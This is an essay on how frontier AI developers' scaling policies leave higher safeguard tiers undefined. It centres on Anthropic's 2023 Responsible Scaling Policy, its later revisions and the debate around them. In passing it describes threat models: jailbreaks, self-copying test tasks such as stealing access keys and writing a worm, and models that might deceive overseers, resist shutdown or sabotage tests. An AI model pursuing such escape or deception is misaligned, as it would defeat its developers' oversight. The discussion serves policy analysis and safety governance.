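# Leaving the safeguards for more dangerous AI models undefined until models approach them

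## What it means to leave a safeguard tier unwritten

The companies that build the most capable AI models publish policies on how they will handle dangerous abilities in future models. Anthropic (2023) published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in 2024. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to adopt similar policies. The policies began as voluntary documents that each company wrote and could revise itself.

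They share a basic design. A *capability threshold* is a stated level of dangerous ability in a model, such as being able to guide a beginner through making a biological weapon. A *safeguard tier* is the set of protections the developer promises for models at that level. The protections may cover misuse by customers, theft of the model, or misbehaviour by the model itself, and they are supposed to become stricter as the thresholds rise.

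Developers have tended to write the lower tiers in some detail and leave gaps in the upper ones. A company may leave a tier unwritten by naming a level of ability far beyond anything it has built and deferring the protections for that level to a later version of its policy. Supporters see the gap as an honest admission that nobody yet knows what the protections should be. Critics reply that it leaves the worst dangers without rules, and that the developer will end up writing those rules when it most wants them to be easy to meet.

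### One commitment, worked through

An *if-then commitment* is a promise of the form "if a model can do X, we will have safeguards Y in place." Holden Karnofsky, who helped the evaluation nonprofit METR develop the idea in 2023, worked through an example involving chemical and biological weapons in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Few people have the expertise to make such a weapon, and fewer still also want to. An expert might be able to coach a novice remotely, trading advice, photographs and video. A model that could do the same would make that coaching available to anyone with access to it.

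Karnofsky sets the threshold at the point where a model's advice gives a malicious person a substantial chance (perhaps more than 10 percent) of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. He has in mind someone with a college education but no deep expertise, and with perhaps $50,000 and six months. Above this threshold, the developer may offer the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to extract the advice. It must also store the model where terrorists would be very unlikely to get hold of its weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. A developer that cannot do both should neither release nor keep such a model, which probably means pausing development when warning signs appear.

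A model needs protection against both misuse by its users and theft of its weights. Developers train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding patterns of dialogue, known as jailbreaks, that get round the refusals. Anyone who has the weights can undo the refusal training, so even a perfect defence against jailbreaks would not prevent a thief from misusing the model.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both drawn on a five-level scale of protection against theft from RAND (2024), an American research organisation. *Security*, a talk hosted by the research group FAR.AI, summarises SL1 as protection against amateurs and SL3 as protection against cybercrime syndicates or insiders. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* describes the top level, SL5, as security that could plausibly stop a top-priority operation by the most capable state attackers.

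### Four things a policy can leave blank

An if-then commitment has four separate parts, and a developer can leave any of them unwritten.

| Part | What it settles | In the weapons example |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Which ability calls for stronger protection | A novice gains better than a 10 percent chance of success |
| Test | How the developer finds out whether a model has the ability | Novices attempt laboratory tasks with and without the model |
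| Safeguards | What the developer must put in place | Refusal training, monitoring of requests, specific security controls |
| Standard of adequacy | How anyone judges whether the safeguards are good enough | Skilled attackers try to extract the advice and fail |

Even a careful threshold can leave something undefined. Karnofsky does not specify how much damage counts as catastrophic, though he offers the Covid-19 pandemic, with an estimated 7 to 13 million excess deaths, as one point of reference.

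Testing whether a model has reached the threshold is harder. Ideally, researchers would give ordinary people some equipment and the model, tell them to make and release a weapon, and compare their success with that of a group working without the model. Nobody can run that experiment, but researchers can approximate it with a harmless stand-in for the pathogen, which is expensive and takes months. They can also have a human expert play the part of a future model in a Slack conversation, see which steps novices most need help with, and turn the transcripts into quick automated tests. In 2024, most testers simply asked models questions about chemistry and biology. Those questions are easier than the real task, so a model that does badly on them probably can't replace an expert, but a good score is only weak evidence that it can. Developers can allow for this with a buffer, requiring the stronger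 safeguards when a model comes near the threshold instead of waiting for proof that it has crossed.

People easily confuse which safeguards a tier requires with how well those safeguards must work. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives four typical components of these policies: thresholds, a commitment to test for them, a protocol of safety measures, and a commitment to pause if the developer cannot implement the measures. The list has no separate entry for how well the measures must work. Yet a developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests, monitor all its traffic, and do both badly. A standard such as "a determined attacker reliably fails" leaves the method open but gives the developer a test it can fail, and a company can adopt it years before it knows which methods will work. A tier with a standard but no list of safeguards is therefore only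 partly blank. If the tier has neither, the developer has promised little more than to think about the matter later.

An unwritten tier can stay blank while the models improve. To guard against this, a developer can set itself a deadline for writing the tier, give an outside body a say, or adopt a *default halt*, under which development stops at the threshold unless someone has specified the safeguards.

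### The case for waiting

Anthropic modelled its tiers loosely on the biosafety levels, the US government's standards for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Schuett and colleagues use these standards as an example of rule-based regulation, with each level requiring specific containment measures, down to where a laboratory puts its handwashing sinks. The rules can be this exact because the pathogens at the top level, such as Ebola, already exist. Scientists have studied how they spread and can check whether a given barrier stops them.

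Nobody can do the same for a model that hasn't been trained. Anthropic acknowledged this in its 2023 policy and gave it as the reason for defining only the next tier in advance. The comparison with biosafety fails in other ways too. A model may do far more with different prompts, extra training or new tools, whereas a virus in a freezer does not gain new abilities. Biosafety officers also work with containment methods that already exist. Anthropic warned that its higher tiers might require technical breakthroughs, including ways to provide positive evidence that a model is safe, which it said were generally not available in 2023.

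Schuett and colleagues made the argument from ignorance more generally. They contrasted rules, such as a speed limit of 70 miles per hour, with principles, such as driving at a reasonable speed. They argued that lawmakers should write specific rules only when they understand the risk and know which behaviour would reduce it. They thought neither condition held for frontier AI in 2024. Attempts to set thresholds were new, there was no best practice for dangerous-capability tests, and experts disagreed widely about which safeguards suited which abilities. They concluded that any legal duty to have a scaling policy should stay fairly abstract for now.

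Specifying safeguards in detail early can do harm as well as waste effort. Firms that face a list of rules may follow them only superficially or game them, and Schuett and colleagues cite Volkswagen's cheating on diesel emissions as an example. They also cite American nuclear regulation, which began with specific requirements for reactors. Those requirements did not prevent the accident at Three Mile Island, and many people still thought them too burdensome. From the 1990s the regulator moved towards principles.

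Safeguards for AI can become outdated quickly. For several years, much of the work on getting models to refuse harmful requests relied on training them with human feedback. By 2024, some research suggested that developers might do better by directly changing a model's internal representations of harmful behaviour. A company that had written the older method into its top tier would have promised the wrong safeguard, and the public might have been reassured by that promise.

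The legal scholar Louis Kaplow offers a way to weigh these considerations. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, treats the choice largely as one of timing. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act. A standard gets its content afterwards, when a court or an official judges what someone did. Rules usually cost more to write. Standards cost more to use, since each person has to work out what they require and each adjudicator has to do so again. It follows that settling the content in advance saves money when

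n × c > D

where n is the number of times people will apply the law, c is the saving each time from having a rule, and D is the extra cost of drafting one. Millions of drivers consult a speed limit every day, so the drafting pays for itself many times over. Only a few companies will reach a top safeguard tier, and each may do so only once or twice. If the threat changes before anyone gets there, the drafting has bought nothing. On these costs alone, waiting looks sensible.

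Kaplow's article, however, also gives a reason to write early. People who can easily find out what the law requires are more likely to follow it, and a requirement defined only after they act cannot guide them. For most conduct that is tolerable, because a court can award damages and others will learn from the case. A judgment does much less good after a catastrophe. Even a single application of a safeguard tier could matter enough to justify a great deal of drafting beforehand.

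An unwritten tier also differs from a legal standard in who interprets it. After a crash, a court rather than the driver decides what "reasonable speed" meant. Under a voluntary policy, the company that wants to release the model also decides what the unwritten tier requires.

### The case against waiting

Some safeguards take years to build. Security is the clearest case, because it depends on many practices and a weakness in one can undo the rest. RAND warned in 2024 that if AI advances quickly, adequately protecting model weights will require investments "starting today" and well beyond what companies seemed likely to make. RAND also judged that its top security level, SL5, was not yet achievable, which Anthropic (2026) cited when it rewrote its policy. A developer that waits until a model is nearly finished to work out what a tier requires may need several more years to meet those requirements.

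A written tier gives the people who must do that work something to plan around. Without one, it is hard for them to ask for a budget. Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment essay describes a company that estimates when a dangerous ability will arrive and staffs its teams to have the protections ready by then. Anthropic, which had written down its third tier, similarly reported that its security, trust and safety, red-teaming and interpretability teams had to greatly increase hiring to have a reasonable chance of being ready for it.

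The more troubling objection concerns incentives, and its classic statement comes from economics. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that a government often does not do best by choosing, at each moment, the best policy for the situation it is in. Suppose it would be best for nobody to build houses on a flood plain. If people believed the government would never build levees there, they would stay away. But they know that once the houses are up, the government will find it better to protect them than to let them flood. So people reasonably build the houses, and the government then reasonably builds the levees, even though it would have been better to leave the plain empty.

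Patents are an even clearer example of the temptation to break a promise. A government promises inventors a monopoly so that they will invent. Once the invention exists, society would gain if the government cancelled the monopoly and let everyone copy it, but inventors who expected this would not have bothered to invent.

In the two-period version of the argument, people choose an action x₁ in the first period and x₂ in the second. The government's policies are π₁ and π₂, and S measures how well society does. People's first action depends partly on the policy they expect later, so x₁ = X₁(π₁, π₂), while x₂ = X₂(x₁, π₁, π₂). A government that waits until the second period treats x₁ as finished business and chooses π₂ so that

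∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂π₂ + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0

A government planning from the start would add a further term to the left-hand side before setting it to zero:

∂X₁/∂π₂ · (∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂x₁)

This term is the effect that expecting the later policy has on what people do earlier. Someone who decides late leaves this effect out. The early and late choices agree only if the term is zero, which happens when expectations do not affect early behaviour or when that behaviour does not matter.

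For an AI developer, the training run, the chip contracts and the customers waiting for the product correspond to the houses. Once a finished model is sitting idle and each week of delay costs money, the company will probably fill in the blank tier with safeguards it already has or can have soon. Staff, investors and rivals can all guess this, and if they expect it, they have less reason to prepare anything stricter. By the time the company defines the tier, the lenient version may be the best choice left.

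This can happen even when everyone is honest and far-sighted. Kydland and Prescott assumed a government that wants what is best for society, never changes its aims and understands the effects of its actions. AI developers start from a worse position. Schuett and colleagues assume that market pressure will lead developers to spend too little on safety, particularly if much of the harm would fall on other people.

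The economic argument has important limits here. It does not depend on anyone being ignorant, whereas ignorance is the whole reason for leaving the tier blank. A firm commitment to the wrong safeguards also has drawbacks. Writing a tier down does not make it binding, either. A law against building would keep houses off the flood plain, but an AI developer that can rewrite its policy at will faces much the same temptation with a written tier as with a blank one, although outsiders can at least see what it has changed.

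That visibility is a major purpose of a written tier. Outsiders can compare a company's conduct with its stated safeguards and complain if the two differ, but they can't do this if the safeguards are unwritten. Schuett and colleagues accept that principles are harder to verify than rules and can leave nobody clearly accountable, so they attach conditions to their advice. They say regulators and independent third parties should closely monitor how developers apply the principles, perhaps with officials permanently based in the companies' offices. Governments should urgently build the expertise to do this, and the requirements should probably become more specific over time. A company that cites their case for flexibility while nobody oversees it is ignoring these conditions.

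Their advice is also for lawmakers, who know much less about the models than the developers do. That is one of their main reasons for keeping the law abstract. A developer can't use the same reason, because it has the test results and employs many of the experts. The developer can still point to the uncertainty that everyone shares. They admit they are undecided about incentives, because companies that cannot be trusted to interpret a principle may also game a rule.

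A post on the forum LessWrong, *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, raises a different worry, that people get used to each new ability as it arrives. It proposes that developers act as if they had written their commitments several years ago. Someone writing in 2020 might have called for a pause once models showed deceptive behaviour, and models have since done so or come close. But nobody can check what a company would have promised in 2020, which is a fair argument for writing promises down at the time. The post does not name the right safeguards either. It concludes that companies should pause because nobody knows what those safeguards are, which amounts to a default halt.

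### Writing imperfect tiers early

Karnofsky accepts much of the case for waiting but still wants developers to commit early. In the Carnegie Endowment essay, he describes the work as experimenting and prototyping, and warns that many of the tests and safeguards of 2024 could look ill-conceived within a year or two. He does not assume that the commitments would be good enough in time if extremely dangerous abilities arrived within a few years. But he argues that commitments can be useful without perfect foresight, because many threats call for similar protections. Strong security for model weights would probably help even against dangers that nobody has thought of.

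He adds a political argument. People who expect a dangerous ability soon and people who doubt it will ever come can sign the same commitment, because it brings protections soon if the ability arrives soon and requires little more than testing if it never does. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) went on to compare risk management with how AI companies develop products, and argued that releasing early and iterating may be the best hope of reducing risk fast enough.

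The argument is strongest for security, where the same protections work against many attackers. It is weaker for a model that might deceive the people overseeing it, since the right protections may depend on how that model works. Even then, a developer could define early what would count as adequate protection and choose the specific controls later. The comparison with products is also imperfect, because a company that ships a rough product hears from customers within days, while a rough safeguard tier can't be tested that way on a model that doesn't exist. The first real feedback may come when the model is nearly ready for release.

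Karnofsky did not expect voluntary commitments to be enough for long. He allowed for escape clauses that would let a developer stop complying if a rival without similar commitments was close to building more capable models. He also doubted that voluntary commitments would stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities, and he wanted regulation stricter than anything developers would impose on themselves.

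## Anthropic's 2023 promise to define the next level before reaching it

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the first of these policies, took effect on 19 September 2023. It sorted models into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with a program that only plays chess at ASL-1 and Anthropic's own model of the time, Claude 2, at ASL-2. Anthropic wrote out safeguards for ASL-3, which it thought it might need within a year or two, but for ASL-4 it set only a deadline. In the policy's summary table of dangerous capabilities and safeguards, the ASL-4 row contains only a note that Anthropic will define the capabilities and the warning-sign evaluations before it trains ASL-3 models, and the ASL-5 row contains only an ellipsis.

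Anthropic said that if it defined every future level in 2023, the definitions "would almost certainly not stand the test of time". Instead, it made "iterative commitments" to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, ASL-5 by the time it reached ASL-4, and so on. It hoped this would ensure there were always guardrails for the next model.

Anthropic defined ASL-3 in detail before it had built a model at that level. A model would qualify if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. To test for self-copying, Anthropic listed five sample tasks, each meant to take a human expert two to eight hours. One was to set up a convincing imitation of Anthropic's service to steal customers' access keys. Another was to write a worm, controlled by a language model, that would spread to poorly secured machines.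 A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, and passing half the tasks would trigger ASL-3.

Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic had to make theft of the weights unlikely for criminals and terrorists and expensive for states. Before deploying it, the company had to have world-class experts try and fail to get catastrophic help from it, probably over dozens of hours on each topic. ASL-3 was not fully defined either, since Anthropic described the five tasks as placeholders and was still developing its tests for biological weapons. But readers could tell roughly what the company was promising for ASL-3, which they could not do for ASL-4.

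### Different wordings of the promise

Anthropic worded its promise about ASL-4 differently in different places, and some versions would have required much more work than others.

| Wording | What Anthropic had to produce | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| "Define ASL-4", in the policy's opening pages | Unclear: perhaps the safeguards, perhaps only the threshold | By the time it reached ASL-3 |
| Define ASL-4 capabilities and warning-sign evaluations, in the summary table and the detailed commitments | A threshold and the tests for it | Before training beyond the point where a model triggers the ASL-3 tests |
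| Write the ASL-4 measures, in the launch announcement | The safeguards themselves | Before reaching ASL-3 |
| Define the next level and implement its containment measures, in response rule 2b | A full definition, plus working protections against theft and escape | Before resuming training of a model close to the next level |

The meaning of "define ASL-4" depends on a footnote, where Anthropic wrote that "ASL-N" refers primarily to a set of safety measures and only colloquially to a kind of model. By that usage, defining ASL-4 means writing down its safeguards. But Anthropic introduces the promise by referring to future levels "and their safety measures", as if the two were separate.

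The promise about evaluations is narrower and appears more often. It required Anthropic to describe the dangerous abilities and devise tests that would give early warning of them, without defining the safeguards or a standard for judging whether they were good enough. Anthropic gave this promise some force by listing it among the containment measures required before training an ASL-3 model, so training had to wait if the ASL-4 tests weren't ready.

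Anthropic made a stronger promise in the launch announcement. It wrote that the ASL-4 measures "aren't yet written" and that it was committed to writing them before reaching ASL-3. To keep that promise, the company would have had to define the safeguards a full level ahead, while some of the methods it might need, such as examining a model's internal mechanisms for signs of danger, were still unsolved research problems.

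Rule 2b required the most, but it applied at a later stage. If a model set off an alarm and turned out to be close to the next level, Anthropic could not resume training until it had defined that level, updated the policy and put the containment measures into practice. Training of a model near ASL-4 would therefore halt by default.

The narrow promise and rule 2b can be read together as a sensible two-stage plan. Anthropic would develop the tests for ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, and if a model triggered them before the safeguards existed, it would pause, as the policy describes. But Anthropic did not describe this plan in its announcement, and neither did its chief executive. In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*, given on 1 November 2023, he told governments that "ASL-4 must be rigorously defined by the time ASL-3 is reached." Most listeners would have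 taken that to include the safeguards.

Anthropic interpreted its own policy, so when the deadline arrived, it could choose the reading that it had met. In May 2025, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* quoted the opening wording to criticize the company.

### Alarms, buffers and the pause

All these deadlines depended on Anthropic noticing that it was about to reach a level. A model's abilities grow during training, and serious tests take time, so a company can pass a threshold before it finds out. Anthropic's answer was to test often and to design the tests to give warning before a model reached the threshold.

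Anthropic measured progress in *effective compute*, which is roughly the amount of computation a model would have needed if training techniques had not improved. If a new technique lets a company train an equally good model with half the computation, a training run using that technique counts as twice its actual size. Anthropic proposed to track effective compute by measuring the model's performance, for example how well it predicts text it has not seen.

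Anthropic would test for the next level's abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. It would also test every three months, because people keep finding better ways to use a model after its training ends. It would set the tests to trigger below the level of ability it was worried about, aiming for a sixfold safety buffer in effective compute.

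The buffer has to be larger than the growth in effective compute between tests. If a model becomes dangerous at effective compute D, a sixfold buffer means the alarm should go off at D/6. In the worst case, Anthropic tests a model just below D/6 and the alarm does not go off. The next test comes after fourfold growth, at about two-thirds of D. The alarm then goes off before the model is dangerous, but the model's effective compute could grow only another 1.5-fold before reaching D. With a threefold buffer, the model could have become dangerous between tests.

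These calculations depend on ability rising smoothly with effective compute, which Vaniver, an early reader of the policy, doubted in *Vaniver's thoughts on Anthropic's RSP*. He pointed out that testing can prove that a capability is present but not that it is absent. He thought capabilities might appear suddenly, and was not convinced that Anthropic's testing interval was short enough. Amodei accepted part of this in his summit remarks. He said that overall progress was predictable but that nobody could say when a model would pick up a particular dangerous skill, and compared this to a car industry in which each new car might come with a rocket boost.

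If an alarm went off and the next level's containment measures were ready, Anthropic would switch them on and continue training. If they weren't ready, it would pause and investigate. If it concluded that the test had been too cautious, it would write a new one and update the policy before continuing. If the danger was real, rule 2b applied. If the model had already passed the next level, the company would immediately lock down the weights, and its senior staff would decide whether to delete them. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

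The weak point is that Anthropic alone could decide that a test was too cautious, and it would be making that decision with a model already partly trained.

Anthropic could also change the policy itself. Its board of directors had to approve changes, after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a panel that Amodei described as external experts with no financial stake in the company. The policy did not give the trust a veto. Anthropic had to publish each change before acting on it. The policy also allowed Anthropic to loosen the rules substantially in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. It would then consult governments and make its reasons public as far as possible.

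So the board could approve a weak definition of ASL-4 or drop the promise to define it, but the procedure ensured that the board could not do either by accident or in secret.

### The sketch of ASL-4

Near the end of the policy, Anthropic guessed at what ASL-4 might involve. It warned that the guesses were so speculative that the final version would probably bear little resemblance to them. The sketch was not binding, but Anthropic included it so that preparations could start as early as possible.

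Anthropic suggested that any of three kinds of ability might put a model at ASL-4. First, AI might become the main source of national security risk in a major field such as cyberattacks, so that security professionals discussing the field would mostly be discussing AI. A related test was whether releasing the model without safeguards could cause millions of deaths. Second, a model might be able to copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown indefinitely in the real world, though people could still stop it with a focused effort. Third, a model's weights might massively boost a malicious group's efforts to build dangerous AI.

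The matching safeguards were demanding:

- **Security.** Theft should be prohibitively costly for a state, even one with help from a significant number of Anthropic's employees and from the model itself. This would mean better security than the strongest technology companies had in 2023, and might include rooms built to the standards of intelligence agencies.
- **An affirmative case.** Anthropic would need enough scientific understanding to argue positively that its models would not try to undermine its safety measures or cause a catastrophe. Failing to find evidence of danger would not be enough.
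- **Monitoring.** Automated systems would watch all use of the model, inside and outside the company, for attempts to cause harm, steal weights or tamper with training. An alarm would trigger a shutdown, and testers would check that a model could not do serious damage before anyone noticed.
- **External audits.** Outsiders would verify the other measures, because an ASL-4 laboratory could impose such large costs on everyone else.

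Anthropic also warned that testing these models might be extremely hard, since a model could be able to sabotage the test.

Despite its disclaimers, the sketch partly defines ASL-4, because its requirements for security and for an affirmative case are standards that a company could fail. Anthropic could have adopted them provisionally and required itself to explain any later weakening. Instead, it called the whole sketch speculation, which got it credit for thinking ahead and left it free to require something easier.

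### How much warning the deadline gave

In the sketch, Anthropic also wrote that sufficient security for ASL-4 would probably need new research and "multiple years of advance planning". A promise to define ASL-4 on reaching ASL-3 may not give that much notice, depending on how far apart the levels are and how fast models improve.

Anthropic gave no figure for either, so any calculation needs an assumption. Suppose effective compute grows by a factor g each year. The time it takes to grow by a factor G is then

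months = 12 × log G / log g

If g is 10, fourfold growth takes about 7 months and sixfold growth about 9. Tenfold growth a year is an illustrative assumption, but a reasonable one. Amodei told the summit that the computation available for AI was growing eightfold a year, and effective compute also counts improvements in technique.

| Assumed yearly growth | Time for 4x (testing interval) | Time for 6x (safety buffer) | Gap between levels that gives two years' notice |
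|---|---|---|---|
| 4x | 12 months | 15.5 months | 16x |
| 8x | 8 months | 10 months | 64x |
| 10x | 7 months | 9 months | 100x |

"Multiple years" means at least about two years, and effective compute that grows tenfold a year will grow 100-fold in that time. If Anthropic's security team starts work on the day the company reaches ASL-3 and publishes the ASL-4 requirements, it will finish in time only if reaching ASL-4 takes at least 100 times as much effective compute as reaching ASL-3. If it takes only ten times as much, the team has one year, and training must then stop for another year while the team finishes.

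The narrow wording would leave Anthropic in a worse position. It could reach ASL-3 having written only the ASL-4 tests, and leave the ASL-4 safeguards undefined until a model triggered one of those tests. The team would then start its multi-year project with training already halted. A rival that was equally far along and kept training could reach the dangerous level about nine months later.

A deadline set at the previous level therefore guarantees that the next level is defined before models reach it, but the definition might come three years or three months ahead. If the notice is too short, the company has to accept a long pause or write requirements that it can meet sooner.

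Anthropic could have tied the deadline to the lead time, for instance by promising to settle the ASL-4 security requirements two years before it expected to need them. It already planned to forecast each new model's abilities before training, including the chance that the model would reach the next level. But it described these forecasts as information for executives and the board, and attached no commitments to them. A reasonable argument for that choice is that forecasts can be wrong, and a company can always forecast that the danger is far away, while a test result is harder to dispute. Anthropic could have combined the two by making the definition due at either the forecast-based deadline or the test result, whichever came first.

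Much depended on whether Anthropic started work before the deadline. Amodei said that the company built the policy into its product and research plans, and told staff that missing an RSP deadline would directly affect its ability to train models and ship products on time. That pressure works well when staff know what they have to build, but for ASL-4 they had only a sketch.

### The debate in autumn 2023

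The policy came out six weeks before the British government's AI Safety Summit. Ministers had asked leading AI companies to set out their safety policies for the summit, and Anthropic's response included *Responsible Capability Scaling*, which described ASL-4 as "not yet defined as it is too far from present systems". People who worried about AI catastrophe argued through October over whether that was acceptable. Some of the policy's strongest defenders had helped to create it.

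Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic who had worked on the policy, argued in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023) that developers should leave "an explicitly empty hole" in their policies for the most dangerous models. He based this on a distinction between two kinds of test. A capability evaluation tests whether a model could do something if it tried, such as copying itself to another computer. Hubinger thought developers could already do this reliably, with careful work. A safety evaluation tests whether the model *would* try, for example, to talk people out of shutting it down. Nobody knew how to do that reliably, and he expected it to require tests based on an understanding of what goes on inside the model.

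If that is right, any specific safety test written in 2023 for a model capable of seizing power would have been a pretence. Hubinger wanted companies to admit this in their policies and to stop development before the point where they lacked a real test, until the science could provide one. A company that had stopped there would have a strong reason to move people and money from building bigger models to understanding the ones it had.

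He had political reasons too. Companies and governments are more willing to give up future profits than present ones, so they are more easily persuaded to agree to strict conditions for models that do not exist yet. Each early commitment would also build support for the next. He argued that people calling for an immediate pause presumably had some condition in mind for ending it, and that they should campaign to have that condition written into these policies.

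A commenter on *RSPs are pauses done right* feared that people under pressure for results would fill the gap too soon with "the appearance of understanding rather than understanding itself", because that is easier than admitting ignorance. The objection is about what a company does when it reaches the gap before the science is ready, and it doesn't dispute Hubinger's account of the science. Hubinger's answer to that problem depends on governments. He wanted them to turn the voluntary policies into law and eventually make the understanding-based tests compulsory. RSP 1.0 had no such provision, and Anthropic would fill the gap itself with its own board's approval.

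Other critics read this as a promise only to publish something about ASL-4. On their reading, Anthropic could keep its word by announcing that ASL-4 models were those able to replicate in the wild, that it would align them with an improved version of its existing training method, and that it would tighten security. A concrete promise, they said, would name a research problem that Anthropic had to solve or a test that its models had to pass. Some defenders agreed that the ASL-4 section only promised to supply the details later, but thought this was the right approach when nobody could see far ahead.

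The critics were right that Anthropic's promise to define ASL-4 set no minimum for what the definition had to contain. They gave too little weight to rule 2b, which also required Anthropic to have the containment measures working. But a company can implement weak measures quickly, so the required halt could be no stricter than Anthropic's definition of those measures.

Paul Christiano, who had done much of the original thinking behind these policies and was one of the first members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, came closest to a remedy. Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, called the policy a significant step in the right direction. He praised the sketch and the requirement to publish a definition of ASL-4 and tests for it, though he expected security against determined states to be extremely difficult and the affirmative case to need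 new science. He described the deadline for the definition as falling before Anthropic scaled "past ASL-3", which could mean past the ASL-3 alarm, as the policy has it, or out of ASL-3 altogether, a whole level later.

Christiano wanted more detail about ASL-4 so that people could examine it and argue about it. Where that was impossible, he suggested that Anthropic should at least explain how it would decide whether a given set of safeguards was adequate. Anthropic could have included such an explanation in version 1.0. The main excuse for leaving the safeguards undefined is that a company may not know in 2023 what will make an ASL-4 model safe, but it does know who could review the question, what evidence they should see and whether they could say no. Christiano also thought board approval was much better than nothing but much weaker than effective independent oversight.

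METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), written when METR was still called ARC Evals, proposed another way to deal with levels that nobody could yet specify. Some abilities, such as automating AI research, might require protections that depended on major scientific advances. For those, a developer might commit to pause indefinitely until the protections had improved enough. Rule 2b is similar, except that its pause ends once Anthropic has written a definition and carried it out. METR also suggested an escape clause like the one Karnofsky later allowed for, but only for a developer that had exhausted every other way of restraining its rivals and openly told its employees, its board and the authorities that continuing was no longer safe.

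Simeon Campos, who worked on technical standards for AI, thought the whole approach was wrong. In *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, Campos (2023) compared it with other dangerous industries, which first decide how much risk is acceptable and then have to show that they are below that level. American regulators, for example, require nuclear reactor designs to keep the estimated chance of core damage below 1 in 10,000 a year. Anthropic had set no such limit. It wrote that an ASL-3 model was "unlikely" to survive on its own in the outside world, and Campos observed that it makes a huge difference whether this means 1 in 10 or 1 in 1,000. Without numbers, outsiders cannot tell if a company has broken its commitment, and the company can change its standard later. IAPS's *Responsible Scaling*, a review of the policy against the British government's guidance, also put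 verifiable risk thresholds among its top recommendations.

Campos especially doubted that a modest first version would become stricter over time. He asked for evidence that this had ever happened within five years, in any industry. He wrote that aviation had managed it over decades, with "crashes after crashes". He also attacked METR's escape clause, which he called a white knight clause, because every company thinks it is one of the good ones. He was glad that Anthropic had adopted only a weakened form of it.

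A limit on acceptable risk would have applied to ASL-4 without anyone having to define ASL-4. Anthropic could have promised, for example, never to hold a model with more than a stated yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, and decided later how to stay under that limit. That chance is hard to measure. Engineers can estimate how often a reactor will fail because they understand reactors, and Campos used that contrast to show how poorly anyone understood AI. He answered that the nuclear industry had started making such estimates in the 1970s, when it did not understand its risks well either, and had improved with practice. An AI company's first estimates would probably have been very rough, but outsiders could at least have disputed them.

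Hubinger replied to Campos that he agreed the existing policies were insufficient, but that their real disagreement was over whether adopting them would make good regulation easier or harder to get later. He thought it would be easier, because governments would have repeated opportunities to tighten the rules as AI grew more important to the economy. Campos expected dangerous models to arrive too soon for that. Leaving a tier undefined is a smaller problem if there are many years in which to define it, so people who disagreed about how fast AI would advance were bound to disagree about how much the undefined tier mattered.

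Anthropic's speculative sketch of ASL-4 earned some credit even from a critic who thought all the companies' policies inadequate. In *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute called it "a clear recipe for disaster" for companies to keep scaling by default while the most conscientious offered vague conditions for stopping. He would have given every company an F, but he ranked Anthropic's policy first, slightly ahead of OpenAI's, mainly because Anthropic seemed to take the possibility of ASL-4 more seriously and gave it more lip service. His colleague Matthew Gray rated the two about equal.

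Soares also asked what would happen if the alarms worked. If a leading company announces that it cannot safely continue and smaller groups are not far behind, its pause gives the world only the time those groups need to catch up, which may be much less than it takes to solve the problem. He wanted governments to plan for this in advance.

One of the readers who returned to Hubinger's post in early 2025 noted that not even Anthropic had added requirements for ASL-4, about a year and a half after the policy appeared. He thought that this and the political climate made the plan look worse, and he now believed that such policies could amount to a proper pause only if governments enforced them. Hubinger answered that government regulation had always been the second step of his plan.

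## What happened when that promise fell due in May 2025

Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards on 22 May 2025, when it released its model Claude Opus 4. Under the 2023 wording, it should have defined ASL-4 by then, but it had since revised the promise twice. Version 2.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) took effect on 15 October 2024, and version 2.1 (2025) took effect on 31 March 2025, 52 days before the release.

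### Version 2.0 kept the narrow promise

In 2023, Anthropic used "ASL" both for a set of safeguards and, loosely, for the models that needed them. Version 2.0 used the term only for safeguards and described dangerous abilities separately, as capability thresholds. It also divided each ASL into a Deployment Standard, against misuse, and a Security Standard, against theft, so that a model could need one without the other.

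There were two thresholds. A model would pass the weapons threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. It would pass the AI research threshold if it could do the whole job of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, or dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic turned the old threshold for models that could copy themselves into a checkpoint, because it no longer thought that abilities at that level needed ASL-3. It aimed to meet, or nearly meet, the ASL-3 Security Standard by the time a model reached the checkpoint. It would then do more testing and work faster on stronger safeguards.

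Anthropic also gave up the tests it had fixed in advance. Staff now had to make a case that each model was far enough below the thresholds. They had to map the likely routes to harm and show by experiment that the model lacked the necessary skills, even if an attacker removed its safety training. If they couldn't make that case, the company would treat the model as though it had crossed the thresholds. Anthropic said that fixed tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one.

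The first year under version 1.0 had given some support to this view. In a review published with version 2.0, Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left basic techniques out of others. It had also replaced the placeholder self-copying tasks without updating the policy, and in one domain it had not designed its tests to give the promised sixfold safety buffer. The company judged that none of this had posed more than minimal risk. It also said its methods could not predict such a buffer with any confidence, and removed the number from the policy. It extended the time between full rounds of testing from three months to six, unless effective compute grew fourfold sooner.

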